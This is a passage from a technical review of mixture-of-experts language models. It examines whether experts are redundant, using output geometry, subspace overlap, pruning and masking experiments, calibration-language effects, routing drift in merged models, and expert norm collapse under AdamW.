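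A more serious problem with the participation ratio is that its kernel divides every distance by the median distance, so making all the experts ten times further apart changes nothing. At least half of all pairs are no further apart than the median, and with $c = 0.5$ each of those pairs has a similarity of at least $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. These similarities add up over thousands of pairs, so the participation ratio can't exceed about 41 for 64 experts or 59 for 128. If all the experts are equally far apart, it can't exceed 55 however many there are. This contradicts the paper's statement that the kernel approaches the identity matrix, and the participation ratio approaches $N$, when the experts are mutually distinct.

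The paper reports that the participation ratio stayed well below the number of experts for every value of $c$ it tested from 0.35 to 2, and presents this as evidence that the result is robust. Equally distant experts would pass the same test, with participation ratios of about 53 out of 64 at $c = 0.35$ and less than 3 at $c = 2$.

The entropy rank is the most informative of the three because its baseline is close to $N$. Its maximum of 65 percent is far below the 97 percent baseline, so the average outputs are less spread out than independent random vectors of equal length. Duplicate experts would produce this gap, but so would outputs of unequal length, as in the example with lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1. A component that all the average outputs share would also produce it, because the paper doesn't subtract the layer's average before calculating the ranks. Lin shows that a shared average adds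 one large eigenvalue to an otherwise random spectrum. If the shared component had 18 percent of the energy in a layer of 128 otherwise unrelated experts, the entropy rank would fall to about 83, or 65 percent of the total.

A shared component is a kind of duplication, but it takes very few parameters. A constant that every expert adds to every token is 2,048 numbers, while each Qwen3 expert has 4.7 million parameters.

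*From Concentration to Differentiation and Back* (2026) uses the same formula more cautiously. It calculates the entropy rank of a table of routing similarities and describes the result as the table's dimensionality, "rather than a literal count of clusters or solutions". Because the scale depends on how the data is represented, the paper uses only the order of the values.

### What an average output leaves out

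An expert gives a different output for each token, so a single average vector keeps very little information about it. Suppose expert A outputs (1, 1) on one token and (1, −1) on another, while expert B outputs (1, −1) on the first and (1, 1) on the second. Both have the average output (1, 0) and the standard deviations (0, 1). All three effective numbers would count A and B as copies, even though their outputs are perpendicular on every token.

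The effective number can also be too high. If expert B always output what expert A does plus a large constant, the two would have different averages and would count as distinct, although A could replace B if the constant were added to its output. The paper's effective numbers therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many different functions a layer has learned.

### Choosing which experts to keep

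Pruning, which permanently removes experts, is a more practical test. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* proposes two methods that use the experts' average outputs to choose a varied set to keep.

Projection Energy Expert Pruning (PEEP) adds experts one at a time to the set it will keep. From each remaining candidate's average output, it subtracts the part that a combination of the selected experts' averages can reproduce. It then adds the candidate whose leftover direction accounts for the most energy across the whole layer. Distributional Coverage Expert Pruning (DCEP) instead uses the distances $D_{ij}$ to look for a set in which every expert in the layer has a close substitute. Both methods give more weight to experts that the router uses often. After pruning, the router chooses only among the experts that remain.

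The researchers kept 75 or 50 percent of the experts in every layer. Four general tests covered common sense, science questions, broad knowledge and Chinese exam questions. The mathematics tests ranged from school to competition problems, though DeepSeek-V2-Lite couldn't complete the hardest ones. The table gives average scores, including those for REAP, which the researchers treat as the best earlier method.

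| Model and tests | Experts kept | Before pruning | Random choice | REAP | PEEP | DCEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 75% | 59.3 | 41.9 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 50% | 59.3 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 75% | 28.5 | 7.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 50% | 28.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
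| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 75% | 77.3 | 68.6 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 50% | 77.3 | 48.2 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 75% | 79.9 | 48.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 50% | 79.9 | 10.9 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

One of the two new methods has the best average in every row, though its lead over REAP on the general tests is less than a point. If only 65 percent of the experts were distinct, keeping a well-chosen 75 percent should barely lower the scores. This held for Qwen3 on mathematics, where PEEP lost 1.3 points, but not on the general tests, where the better of the new methods lost 5.6 points on Qwen3 and 8.1 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Keeping half the experts sharply lowered nearly every average. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 55.5 to about 28, where guessing would score 25.

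The general average for Qwen3 also combines very different results. With 75 percent of the experts, PEEP slightly raised the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 79.6 to 80.5, but lowered the score on the Chinese exam questions from 86.2 to 68.3. A random choice of experts scored 73.4 on the Chinese questions. The researchers chose the experts for the general tests using 32 samples from C4, a collection of English web pages, so they probably removed experts that looked dispensable because they rarely run on English text, but that matter for Chinese.

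The researchers also ran both methods without weighting by router use, so that the choice of experts depended only on the geometry of their outputs. On Qwen3's general tests, this was worse than choosing experts at random. With 75 percent of the experts kept, PEEP scored 66.2 and DCEP 65.7, against 68.6 for random choice; with 50 percent kept, they scored 44.1 and 43.4, against 48.2. On Qwen3's mathematics tests and throughout DeepSeek-V2-Lite, geometry alone did much better than random choice. The average outputs appear to contain some information about which experts can be removed, but for Qwen3, much of the methods' success appears to depend on how often the router uses each expert.

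### Do experts handle different regions?

In July 2026, Tian and colleagues examined experts' inputs instead of their outputs. They tested a common explanation for running several experts on each token, which is that each expert covers a different part of the hidden state. They studied three layers from each of six models: OLMoE, Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE, Qwen3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6.

For each expert, they collected the hidden states that the router sent to it and found the 128 perpendicular directions in which these varied the most. These directions span the expert's subspace. The distance between two subspaces depends on the 128 principal angles $\theta_i$ between them:

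$$d(U, V) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128} \sin^2\theta_i}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space would be about 0.97 apart. In OLMoE, which has hidden states of that size, the average distance between experts was 0.81 to 0.84, so their subspaces overlapped more than random ones would but were far from identical.

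To judge whether such distances are large, Tian and colleagues divided them by the variation within a single expert. They took many small neighbourhoods of 256 nearby hidden states from the same expert, fitted a subspace to each, and measured how far it lay from the expert's overall subspace. The ratio is their Expert Subspace Separation Index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average distance between two experts' subspaces}}{\text{average distance between an expert's subspace and its own neighbourhoods}}.$$

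Across the 18 layers, the index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. It would be well above 1 if each expert had its own region. Two different experts were therefore about as far apart as one expert was from small parts of itself.

Fitting 128 directions to only 256 points is noisy, and the noise lowers the index by increasing the distances within experts. The index also leaves out experts that received few tokens in the sample. Only about half of the 256 experts in each Qwen3.6 layer qualified, so a small group of rarely used experts with regions of their own wouldn't affect the result.

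The router's choices aren't arbitrary even though the experts' subspaces overlap. For each token, Tian and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lay outside the combined subspaces of the chosen experts, and compared this with other sets of experts of the same size and similar load. In all 18 layers, more of the hidden state lay outside the other sets' subspaces, by a factor of 1.012 to 1.901 (median 1.283). Since each subspace came from tokens that the router had sent to that expert, a ratio above 1 is evidence that the router sorts similar tokens consistently, but not that the experts process those tokens differently.

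### Do the chosen experts complement each other?

A chosen set of experts can fit a token well because each expert suits the token by itself or because the experts suit it especially well in combination. To separate these two cases, Tian and colleagues ranked each token's chosen experts by router score. At each position after the first, they measured how much of the still unexplained part of the hidden state the next expert's subspace covered.

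The experiment independently varied the candidate expert for a given position and its companions. The candidate was either the expert the router chose for that position or a rival, the highest-scoring expert it left out. The companions were either the experts the router ranked above that position or other sets of the same size. If the chosen expert specifically complemented its companions, its lead over the rival should be larger with the actual companions than with substitutes.

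The table illustrates the calculation with four invented levels. The differences between them match the averages that Tian and colleagues found for DeepSeekMoE, after rounding.

| Share of the unexplained part that the candidate covers | Chosen expert | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the actual companions | 15% | 12% | 3 points |
| With substitute companions | 42% | 33% | 9 points |

The interaction is the first lead minus the second, or −6 points. The chosen expert is still the better candidate, but the other experts chosen with it already cover much of what it could add, which reduces its contribution more than the rival's.

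Tian and colleagues calculated this for 39 combinations of model, layer and position: 21 in OLMoE, three in Mixtral and 15 in DeepSeekMoE. In all 39, the chosen expert led its rival when the actual companions were present, and the interaction was negative, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below zero. The interaction averaged −5.5 points for OLMoE and Mixtral together and −5.8 for DeepSeekMoE.

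Much of this effect arises because the actual companions leave little unexplained. When Tian and colleagues kept only the cases where the actual and substitute companions left nearly equal amounts unexplained, about 8 percent of the OLMoE and Mixtral comparisons remained. The interaction was still negative in all 24 combinations for those models, but four confidence intervals included zero and most estimates were much smaller. For the second-ranked expert in OLMoE's layer 4, the interaction shrank from −9.7 to −1.2 points.

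A simpler comparison, which changes the candidate and its companions at once, can mislead. It makes the later chosen experts appear to add less than control experts in all 39 cases, whereas they add more in all 39 when the companions stay fixed. A pruning method that used the simpler comparison would rank the router's own choices below their substitutes.

### Overlapping experts still improve predictions

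These results describe the inputs, and experts with the same inputs can compute different outputs. Tian and colleagues therefore measured what each additional expert contributes to predicting the next token. They kept the router's choices fixed, started with the highest-scoring expert alone, and added the others one at a time.

Adding an expert clearly reduced the prediction loss in 24 of 39 cases. In the other 15, the confidence interval included zero, so the expert might have helped slightly, had no effect or done slight harm. The loss clearly fell in all three Mixtral cases and 17 of 21 OLMoE cases, but in only four of 15 DeepSeekMoE cases. None of the five additions in DeepSeekMoE's layer 7 had a clear effect. DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts were active throughout, which may have reduced how much the routed experts could lower the loss.

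OLMoE's layer 16 gives the clearest contrast between geometry and usefulness:

| Rank of the added expert | Interaction (points) | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.5 | 0.091 |
| 3 | −8.0 | 0.054 |
| 4 | −7.6 | 0.038 |
| 5 | −6.3 | 0.025 |
| 6 | −5.3 | 0.014 |
| 7 | −3.5 | 0.007 |
| 8 | −1.8 | 0.003 |

The experts with the most strongly negative interactions improved the predictions the most. Higher-ranked experts should contribute more anyway because their gates are larger. Even so, a pruning method that treated a negative interaction as a sign of redundancy would remove the most useful of these seven experts first.

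Tian and colleagues also replaced experts with substitutes. In seven of the nine layers they tested, replacing only the top-ranked expert did more damage than replacing all the lower-ranked ones together. The exceptions were OLMoE's layers 8 and 16, where replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more damage.

Finally, they trained small six-layer models from scratch in two designs. One ran one of four experts on each token, and the other ran two of eight experts half as wide. The two designs differed by less than 0.04 percent in parameter count and arithmetic per token. The models that ran two experts had a lower validation loss with all three random seeds, by 0.102 on average. This is limited evidence about large models, because the test models had only 27 million parameters, trained on only 20 million tokens, and still had a loss above 5. The designs also differed in both the number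 and width of experts, so the gain could come from the router having more combinations to choose from.

Tian and colleagues conclude that overlap between experts' input subspaces can help identify candidates for pruning but can't establish that an expert is redundant. They recommend testing how each removal affects the model's predictions with the remaining experts in place, because removing one expert changes what the others must contribute.

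## What removing or swapping experts shows

Most claims that mixture-of-experts models waste capacity rest on removal tests. Researchers delete or switch off some of a trained model's experts and find that its scores hardly change. Getting from that observation to wasted capacity takes three steps:

1. Researchers can remove many experts with little measured loss.
2. An expert that a model can lose duplicates what other experts do.
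3. Duplicated parameters are wasted capacity.

The evidence for step 1 is strong on tasks that resemble the text researchers used to choose the experts, and much weaker on other tasks. Step 2 often fails, and there is almost no direct evidence on step 3.

### Deleting half the experts

Every method in this section that chooses experts by how the model uses them needs calibration text, which researchers run through the model to record that use. The simplest methods delete the experts that receive the fewest tokens. In *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024), Xudong Lu and colleagues tried every possible set of experts in a layer and kept the set whose output stayed closest to the original. There are only 70 ways to keep four experts in an eight-expert layer like Mixtral's, but about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to keep half of 128, so exhaustive search became impossible as layers gained experts.

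Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, credit that search with large improvements over deletion by frequency. Their own method, REAP, gives each expert a single score:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x) \rVert,$$

where $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$. The score is the average size of the expert's gated output on the tokens it receives, so a rarely used expert can still score high. It comes from a bound on the damage. If expert $j$ goes and the router promotes expert $i$ in its place, the swap changes the layer's output by at most $g_j(\lVert f_j\rVert + \lVert f_i\rVert)$, leaving aside a small rescaling of the other gates. REAP deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer and does no retraining.

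The table gives scores before and after REAP deleted half the routed experts in every layer. GLM-4.5-Air is a 107-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Qwen3-Coder is a large model that Alibaba built for programming.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 → 54.1 | 88.7 → 85.7 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 → 51.5 | 88.2 → 85.7 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
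| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 → 61.9 | – | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.1 → 62.4 | – | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Removing experts cut about half a trillion parameters from Kimi K2 but lowered its code score by less than a point. Its score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose slightly, from 55.4 to 57.6. However, its multiple-choice score fell by 13.7 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell by 21.8. Lasby and colleagues calibrated the models on text that matched the code and mathematics tests, but that explains only part of the contrast, since calibrating on general web text improved the multiple-choice scores only slightly.

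The results depended heavily on which experts were removed. Deleting the half of Kimi K2's experts that received the fewest tokens cut the model's code score from 63.1 to 5.6.

In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) return to the 2024 goal of reproducing the layer's output, but replace the exhaustive search with a continuous optimisation. They report gains of up to 15 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16 on Mixtral over the best earlier methods. Their method also adjusts the weights of the remaining experts, so better selection accounts for only part of the gain.

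*OMP-MoE* (2026) comes closest to removing experts without loss. It shows that Qwen3-30B-A3B can do without half its experts, with little loss of accuracy, on a single task known in advance. When the experts were removed using mathematical calibration text, the model scored 89.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 89.1 for the full model. With code as the calibration text, it scored 89.6 percent on the HumanEval programming test, against 93.3 for the full model.

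### What the calibration text leaves out

Experts that look dispensable on one kind of text may be essential on another. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) chose experts to delete using two calibration sets, one of programming exercises and one of records of AI agents repairing software. They compared the resulting lists of experts with the Jaccard index, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged about 0.6 between the two sets and more than 0.95 between repeated runs on the same kind of text. The lists therefore differed substantially even though both sets involved programming.

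Lasby and colleagues found that calibrating on web pages instead of code sharply lowered code-generation scores, in some cases to zero. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) used general calibration text to delete a quarter of the experts in three models with an earlier method, MoNE, which replaces each deleted expert with its average output. The models kept 92 to 97 percent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 percent of their GSM8K score and at most 17 percent of their code scores. A multiple-choice test requires one prediction per question, whereas a written solution can fail at any of hundreds of tokens.

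Much of this loss comes from the choice of calibration text. Ali and colleagues calibrated on mathematics, removed half of OLMoE's experts and let the router choose among the rest. The model scored 44.3 on GSM8K, against 45.5 before. The choice of calibration data also matters for models that read images. According to *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL did badly on questions about charts when half its experts were removed after calibration on conversations about photographs. Adding other material to the calibration set recovered 13.9 points.

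Pruning experts can damage a model's performance in one language far more than in another. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) pruned four recent models with the REAP method and tested reading comprehension on the same 900 questions in both languages. When they calibrated on English and removed a quarter of the experts, English accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 points and Lithuanian accuracy by 21.4. With one calibration set, Qwen3-30B-A3B's English accuracy fell from 94.3 to 93.3 percent, while its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9 to 22.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

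The difference came from a few experts, since 90 to 94 percent of the experts kept were the same under English and Lithuanian calibration. The experts that English calibration removed had received 20.2 percent of the Lithuanian expert selections but only 13.6 percent of the English ones. In the last layers, eight experts received 55 to 72 percent of the Lithuanian selections, against 19 to 39 percent of the English ones, and English calibration removed some of those eight.

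Lithuanian calibration recovered most of the loss and never significantly hurt English comprehension. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did best, staying within a point of its original comprehension scores in both languages after losing a quarter of its experts. Some models therefore have spare experts, at least for those two languages. With half the experts removed, Lithuanian scores fell by 6 to 15 points in three of the models even with Lithuanian calibration, and Gemma 4 dropped to chance.

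The choice of calibration language seems to matter less for languages with more training text. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) studies the gpt-oss models. According to Rasymas and Kvedaras, it found that English calibration holds up across seven such languages when researchers delete a moderate number of experts, but falls behind when they delete more.

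An expert that stores rare facts would seldom run on any calibration sample, so pruning could delete it and the loss might go unnoticed. Tseng and colleagues included PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Their unpruned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.35 percent on it. After they deleted half of the experts using their own method, calibrated on code, the score rose to 10.2 percent. Deleting parameters doesn't add facts, so the test was probably measuring something else, such as whether the model answered in the expected form, and the scores don't show whether pruning removed rare facts.

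The same experiment shows that one good score can be misleading. The GSM8K score stayed at about 94 percent, slightly above the full model's, but the score on MMLU, which covers broad knowledge, fell from 65 to 50 percent with REAP and to 30 percent with the method of Tseng and colleagues.

### Unimportant and duplicated are different things

A low REAP score means that an expert adds little to the layer's output on the calibration text. The score does not compare the expert with any other. A model may do without an expert because another one duplicates it and can take over, but also because the expert's output is tiny or because the test does not require what the expert learned.

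MoNE replaces some experts with constants, each the average of one expert's outputs. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts with constants of 2,048 numbers each, the model averaged 65.4 percent on nine multiple-choice tests, against 67.2 for the full model. The deleted experts' average output was mostly enough on these tests. No other expert took over their work, so the small loss isn't evidence that they had copies.

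The measured loss also depends on how the layer adjusts after a deletion. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and runs the top two, using the probabilities as gates. If expert 1 is deleted, experts 2 and 3 run instead. They can keep their original gates of 0.3 and 0.2, or the layer can recompute the softmax without expert 1, which raises the gates to 0.5 and 0.33. Ali and colleagues deleted the same half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts both ways. Accuracy was 61.2 percent with the original gates and 56.5 percent with the larger ones. Nearly half of the 10.6-point loss with the larger gates therefore came from the change in gates rather than from the absence of the deleted experts.

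A few experts are also far more important than the rest, which ordinary averages over experts don't show. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite work by Su and colleagues in which deleting three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B could break the model.

Some capacity can also be removed without removing whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removes individual neurons across all experts, guided by their importance in several domains. Six models kept 90 to 98 percent of their performance with a quarter of the neurons removed, and 44 to 88 percent with half removed. Having spare neurons inside an expert is different from having two experts that do the same work.

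Dense models have no experts to duplicate, but they also tolerate losing weights. Rasymas and Kvedaras report that when Wen and colleagues removed half the individual weights from dense models, accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. This is almost the same pattern as with English and Lithuanian in the pruned MoE models. Tolerance to removal is therefore partly a general property of large trained networks, and a fair test of expert redundancy needs a dense model for comparison.

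Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*. They cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to a dense model of 3.3 billion parameters by keeping eight of the 128 experts in each layer and running all eight on every token. They also cut Qwen3-32B, a dense model, to 3.4 billion parameters, then trained both small models to imitate their originals on about four billion tokens.

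| Model | Average of five tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, full | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, full | 81.1 |
| Small model from the MoE model | 58.1 |
| Small model from the dense model | 51.8 |
| Small model with random feed-forward weights | 45.4 |

Starting from the experts gave a score 6.3 points higher than starting from the pruned dense weights. This suggests that an MoE model's capacity is easier to divide into usable pieces than a dense model's. But the small model scored more than 21 points below the MoE model it came from, so the eight chosen experts did not make the other 120 redundant.

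### Why scoring experts one at a time keeps duplicates

A method that scores each expert by itself can make the opposite mistake and keep several copies of one expert while deleting the only expert that does something else. Kim and colleagues prove this with a small layer. With three experts to keep, the layer has five experts and five equally common inputs, A to E. The router sends A to expert 1, B to expert 2, and so on. Each expert's output is a single number:

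| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

The full layer outputs 1 for every input. An expert's score is the router's average confidence when it selects that expert, which is always 1 here, times the typical size of the expert's output over all inputs. That size is $\sqrt{3/5}$ for experts 1 to 3 and $\sqrt{1/5}$ for the other two, so the three copies have the highest scores.

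A dense layer that adds up the copies with fixed weights outputs 0 for D and E whatever the weights are, so its lowest possible mean squared error is 2/5. The outputs of experts 1, 4 and 5 sum to exactly 1 on every input, so keeping these experts gives no error, even though experts 4 and 5 have the lowest scores. If the same construction is extended to keep $K$ experts, the lowest possible error with the copies is $(K-1)/(2K-1)$, which approaches one half as $K$ grows.

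REAP's score would be the same for all five experts, because each outputs 1 with a gate of 1 on the single input it receives. Of the ten ways to keep three experts, three have no error, six have an error of 1/5, and one has an error of 2/5.

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose scores the set as a whole. They build a table whose entry for experts $i$ and $j$ is the average product of their outputs, weighted by their scores, and add a small constant to its diagonal. They then look for the set whose part of the table has the largest determinant. A determinant grows when outputs are large and point in different directions, and it shrinks when two of them coincide. With the constant from their proof, it ranks the sets in the toy layer correctly:

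| Experts kept | Sum of scores | Error | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.32 | 0.4 | 0.0119 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.0163 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.0177 |

The problem is milder in a real model. Kim and colleagues used this score to choose eight of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts one at a time, and the chosen set had an effective rank of 6.31 out of 8, so it contained few near-copies. Choosing for diversity raised the rank to 6.93. After a short training run of 0.3 billion tokens, the small model built from the more diverse set averaged 43.4 percent, against 42.5 percent for the one built from experts chosen one at a time. Scoring experts by how often they were used did much worse, at about 37 percent across their tests.

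Experts also interact because several run on each token. HOPE, a method from Tseng and colleagues, accounts for this by estimating the damage to a token as the square of the total gated output size of its deleted experts. Deleting one expert of size 1 from each of two tokens gives an estimated total damage of 1 + 1 = 2, while deleting two such experts from the same token gives $(1+1)^2 = 4$. HOPE therefore avoids deleting experts that often run together, and at deletion rates of 40 to 50 percent it had a better average rank than REAP and the three other methods in the comparison. But like REAP, it uses only the sizes of the outputs and not their directions, so it can't identify experts that do the same work.

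### Switching off active experts in OLMoE

Masking is more precise than deletion, which changes the whole model at once. With masking, researchers can switch off an expert at one token in one layer and measure how the prediction changes. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) used masking to check whether the statistics that pruning methods rely on predict which experts matter.

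One study of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked the experts active at a token by how often the router uses them, the size of their outputs, how much those outputs vary, and their average gate value. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, it switched off the top-ranked expert, then the bottom-ranked one, and compared the rise in loss. If a statistic measured importance, switching off the top-ranked expert should have raised the loss more. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model passed the study's significance test, and the effects were small and inconsistent in sign.

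Only the gate for the specific token predicted anything, and only in OLMoE's last layer. In the other two models, even this measure showed no reliable difference. Each test had only 200 positions, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

A second experiment, on OLMoE alone, switched off up to seven of a token's eight active experts in one layer, starting with those with the largest gates. In the layers tested between 0 and 9, switching off seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by less than about 8 percent. In layer 15, the last layer, the loss rose by 0.155 with only two experts off and by 0.431 with seven, equivalent to lowering that probability by about 14 and 35 percent. This fits the earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that even the lower-ranked experts in that layer improve predictions.

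Engmann and colleagues describe the early layers' tolerance of expert removal as redundancy. Their experiment replaced the outputs of up to seven experts with zero but never removed all eight, so it doesn't establish that the remaining expert can substitute for the others. If removing all eight also had little effect, the whole layer would matter little for that prediction. This is plausible because removing one expert changed the layer's output 41 times as much in layer 15 as in layer 0. Small outputs can be removed with little effect whether or not they duplicate others. They did not test the layers between 10 and 14.

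They also argue that pruning methods succeed because nearly any choice of experts is harmless in the early layers. The pruning results contradict this as a general explanation. Choosing experts by frequency ruined Kimi K2, while REAP barely affected its code score. In OLMoE itself, Ali and colleagues found that deleting experts by frequency led to scores 4.2 to 7.6 points lower than using MoNE's list. The two kinds of experiment test different things, since the audit compares experts that the router has already picked for a token, whereas a pruning method must choose among all 64, including those the token never uses.

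### Different experts, similar mixtures

The output of an MoE layer is a weighted sum, so two outputs can be close even when they come from different experts. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in merged models, which combine the weights of several specialised versions of one model. Merging changes the hidden states, which changes the router's choices. Across six merged models built from DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3, the router picked a different set of experts than the specialised version's router did in 26.5 to 54.3 percent of cases.

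For a sample of these changes, Wang and colleagues fed the same hidden state to both sets of experts. The most similar pair of entering and departing experts in each case had a cosine similarity averaging only 0.041 to 0.096. But the summed outputs of the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.896 to 0.976, and in all 727 sampled cases the sums were more alike than any pair of swapped experts. They call this functional redundancy at the level of the mixture.

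Some of this agreement is plain arithmetic. Take four active experts whose outputs have length 1 and are perpendicular, with gates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a fifth expert, perpendicular to all of them, replaces the weakest and takes over its gate, the cosine between the two sums is

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2}{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.29}{0.30} = 0.967.$$

No two experts in this example have anything in common. The sums agree because the three strongest experts appear in both.

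To account for this, Wang and colleagues compared each real set with 32 random sets that had the same number of experts, the same overlap and the same gate values. The random sets' average cosine was only 0.112 to 0.147 lower, and still at least 0.75 in every model, so most of the similarity doesn't depend on a special match between the two sets. The remaining gap suggests that the router's alternatives are better matched than random ones, unless the real sets tend to share stronger experts than the random sets do.

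Restoring the original choice of experts throughout the network had no reliable effect on accuracy on science questions, so the changed routes did no detectable harm there. Similar sums of expert outputs can still lead to different answers, because the sums may differ in length and small differences can build up over many layers.

### Whether duplicates are wasted

Even true duplicates may help a network learn, by giving it several chances to find a good function, or protect it when the router makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on the second possibility. They scrambled the router's scores in OLMoE, so that tokens went to the wrong experts, and tested the model on science questions that it had answered with about 51 percent accuracy. Scrambling one layer didn't consistently lower accuracy. Restoring the correct choices of experts recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points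 after they had scrambled four layers, and 26.6 to 32.8 points after all 16.

This tolerance of an error in a single layer could come from redundancy among experts or from the residual connection. Either way, errors add up across layers, so the single-layer masking results are also limited evidence about the effect of deleting experts from the whole model.

There is less evidence on whether a model needs all its experts during training. All the pruned models above began with their full set of experts, so the results don't show whether a model trained from the start with half as many would have done equally well. The comparison by Kim and colleagues shows only that trained experts are a better starting point than random weights for a small model with limited training. Given enough ordinary training, a small model can do better than one cut from a large one. Qwen3-1.7B, with about half as many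 parameters as their best small model, scored 66.6 on the same five tests, while theirs scored 58.1.

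## Experts that stop contributing although tokens still reach them

Experts can also stop contributing during training, before any pruning. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 billion and 180 billion parameters and found whole layers with norm collapse, in which experts shrink although they still receive tokens.

### What happened in the lower layers

Most of the experiments used the 60-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. The first layer is dense, and each of the other 31 has one shared expert and 768 routed experts. A sigmoid router picks eight routed experts for each token, and a balancing bias keeps the load even. About a billion parameters are active at a time. Jin and colleagues made the model sparser, narrower and deeper than most so that the failure would be easier to see. The baseline run used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 for 90,000 steps, or about 280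 billion tokens.

In the lower MoE layers, the norms of the routed experts grew at first and then fell, eventually to less than a tenth of their starting values. The shared expert in those layers and the experts in higher layers kept normal norms. Neither the loss nor, in the end, the load-balance measurements showed a problem. When Jin and colleagues masked every routed expert in an affected layer, the model performed almost as well as before.

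This is a stricter test than the masking in OLMoE, where Engmann and colleagues always left at least one of a token's eight experts running. With all the routed experts off, none could make up for the loss of another, so duplication among them can't explain the result. The routed experts were contributing almost nothing that the rest of the model relied on. Those in one layer hold roughly 1.9 billion parameters, so each dead layer wastes about 3 percent of the model's parameters.

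### How an expert's weights shrink

AdamW doesn't move a weight in proportion to its gradient. It divides the gradient by the gradient's own recent size, so that weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a paper on training MoE models, writes out the steps. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

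$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero (marked with a hat), the weight $w$ changes to

$$w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, is there to prevent division by zero.

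If a gradient has the same size $|g|$ and the same sign at every step, the fraction has the size $r = |g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$. It is close to 1 as long as the gradient is much larger than $\epsilon$, and it collapses when the gradient is much smaller:

| Gradient size | Update with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Update with $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
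| $10^{-10}$ | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

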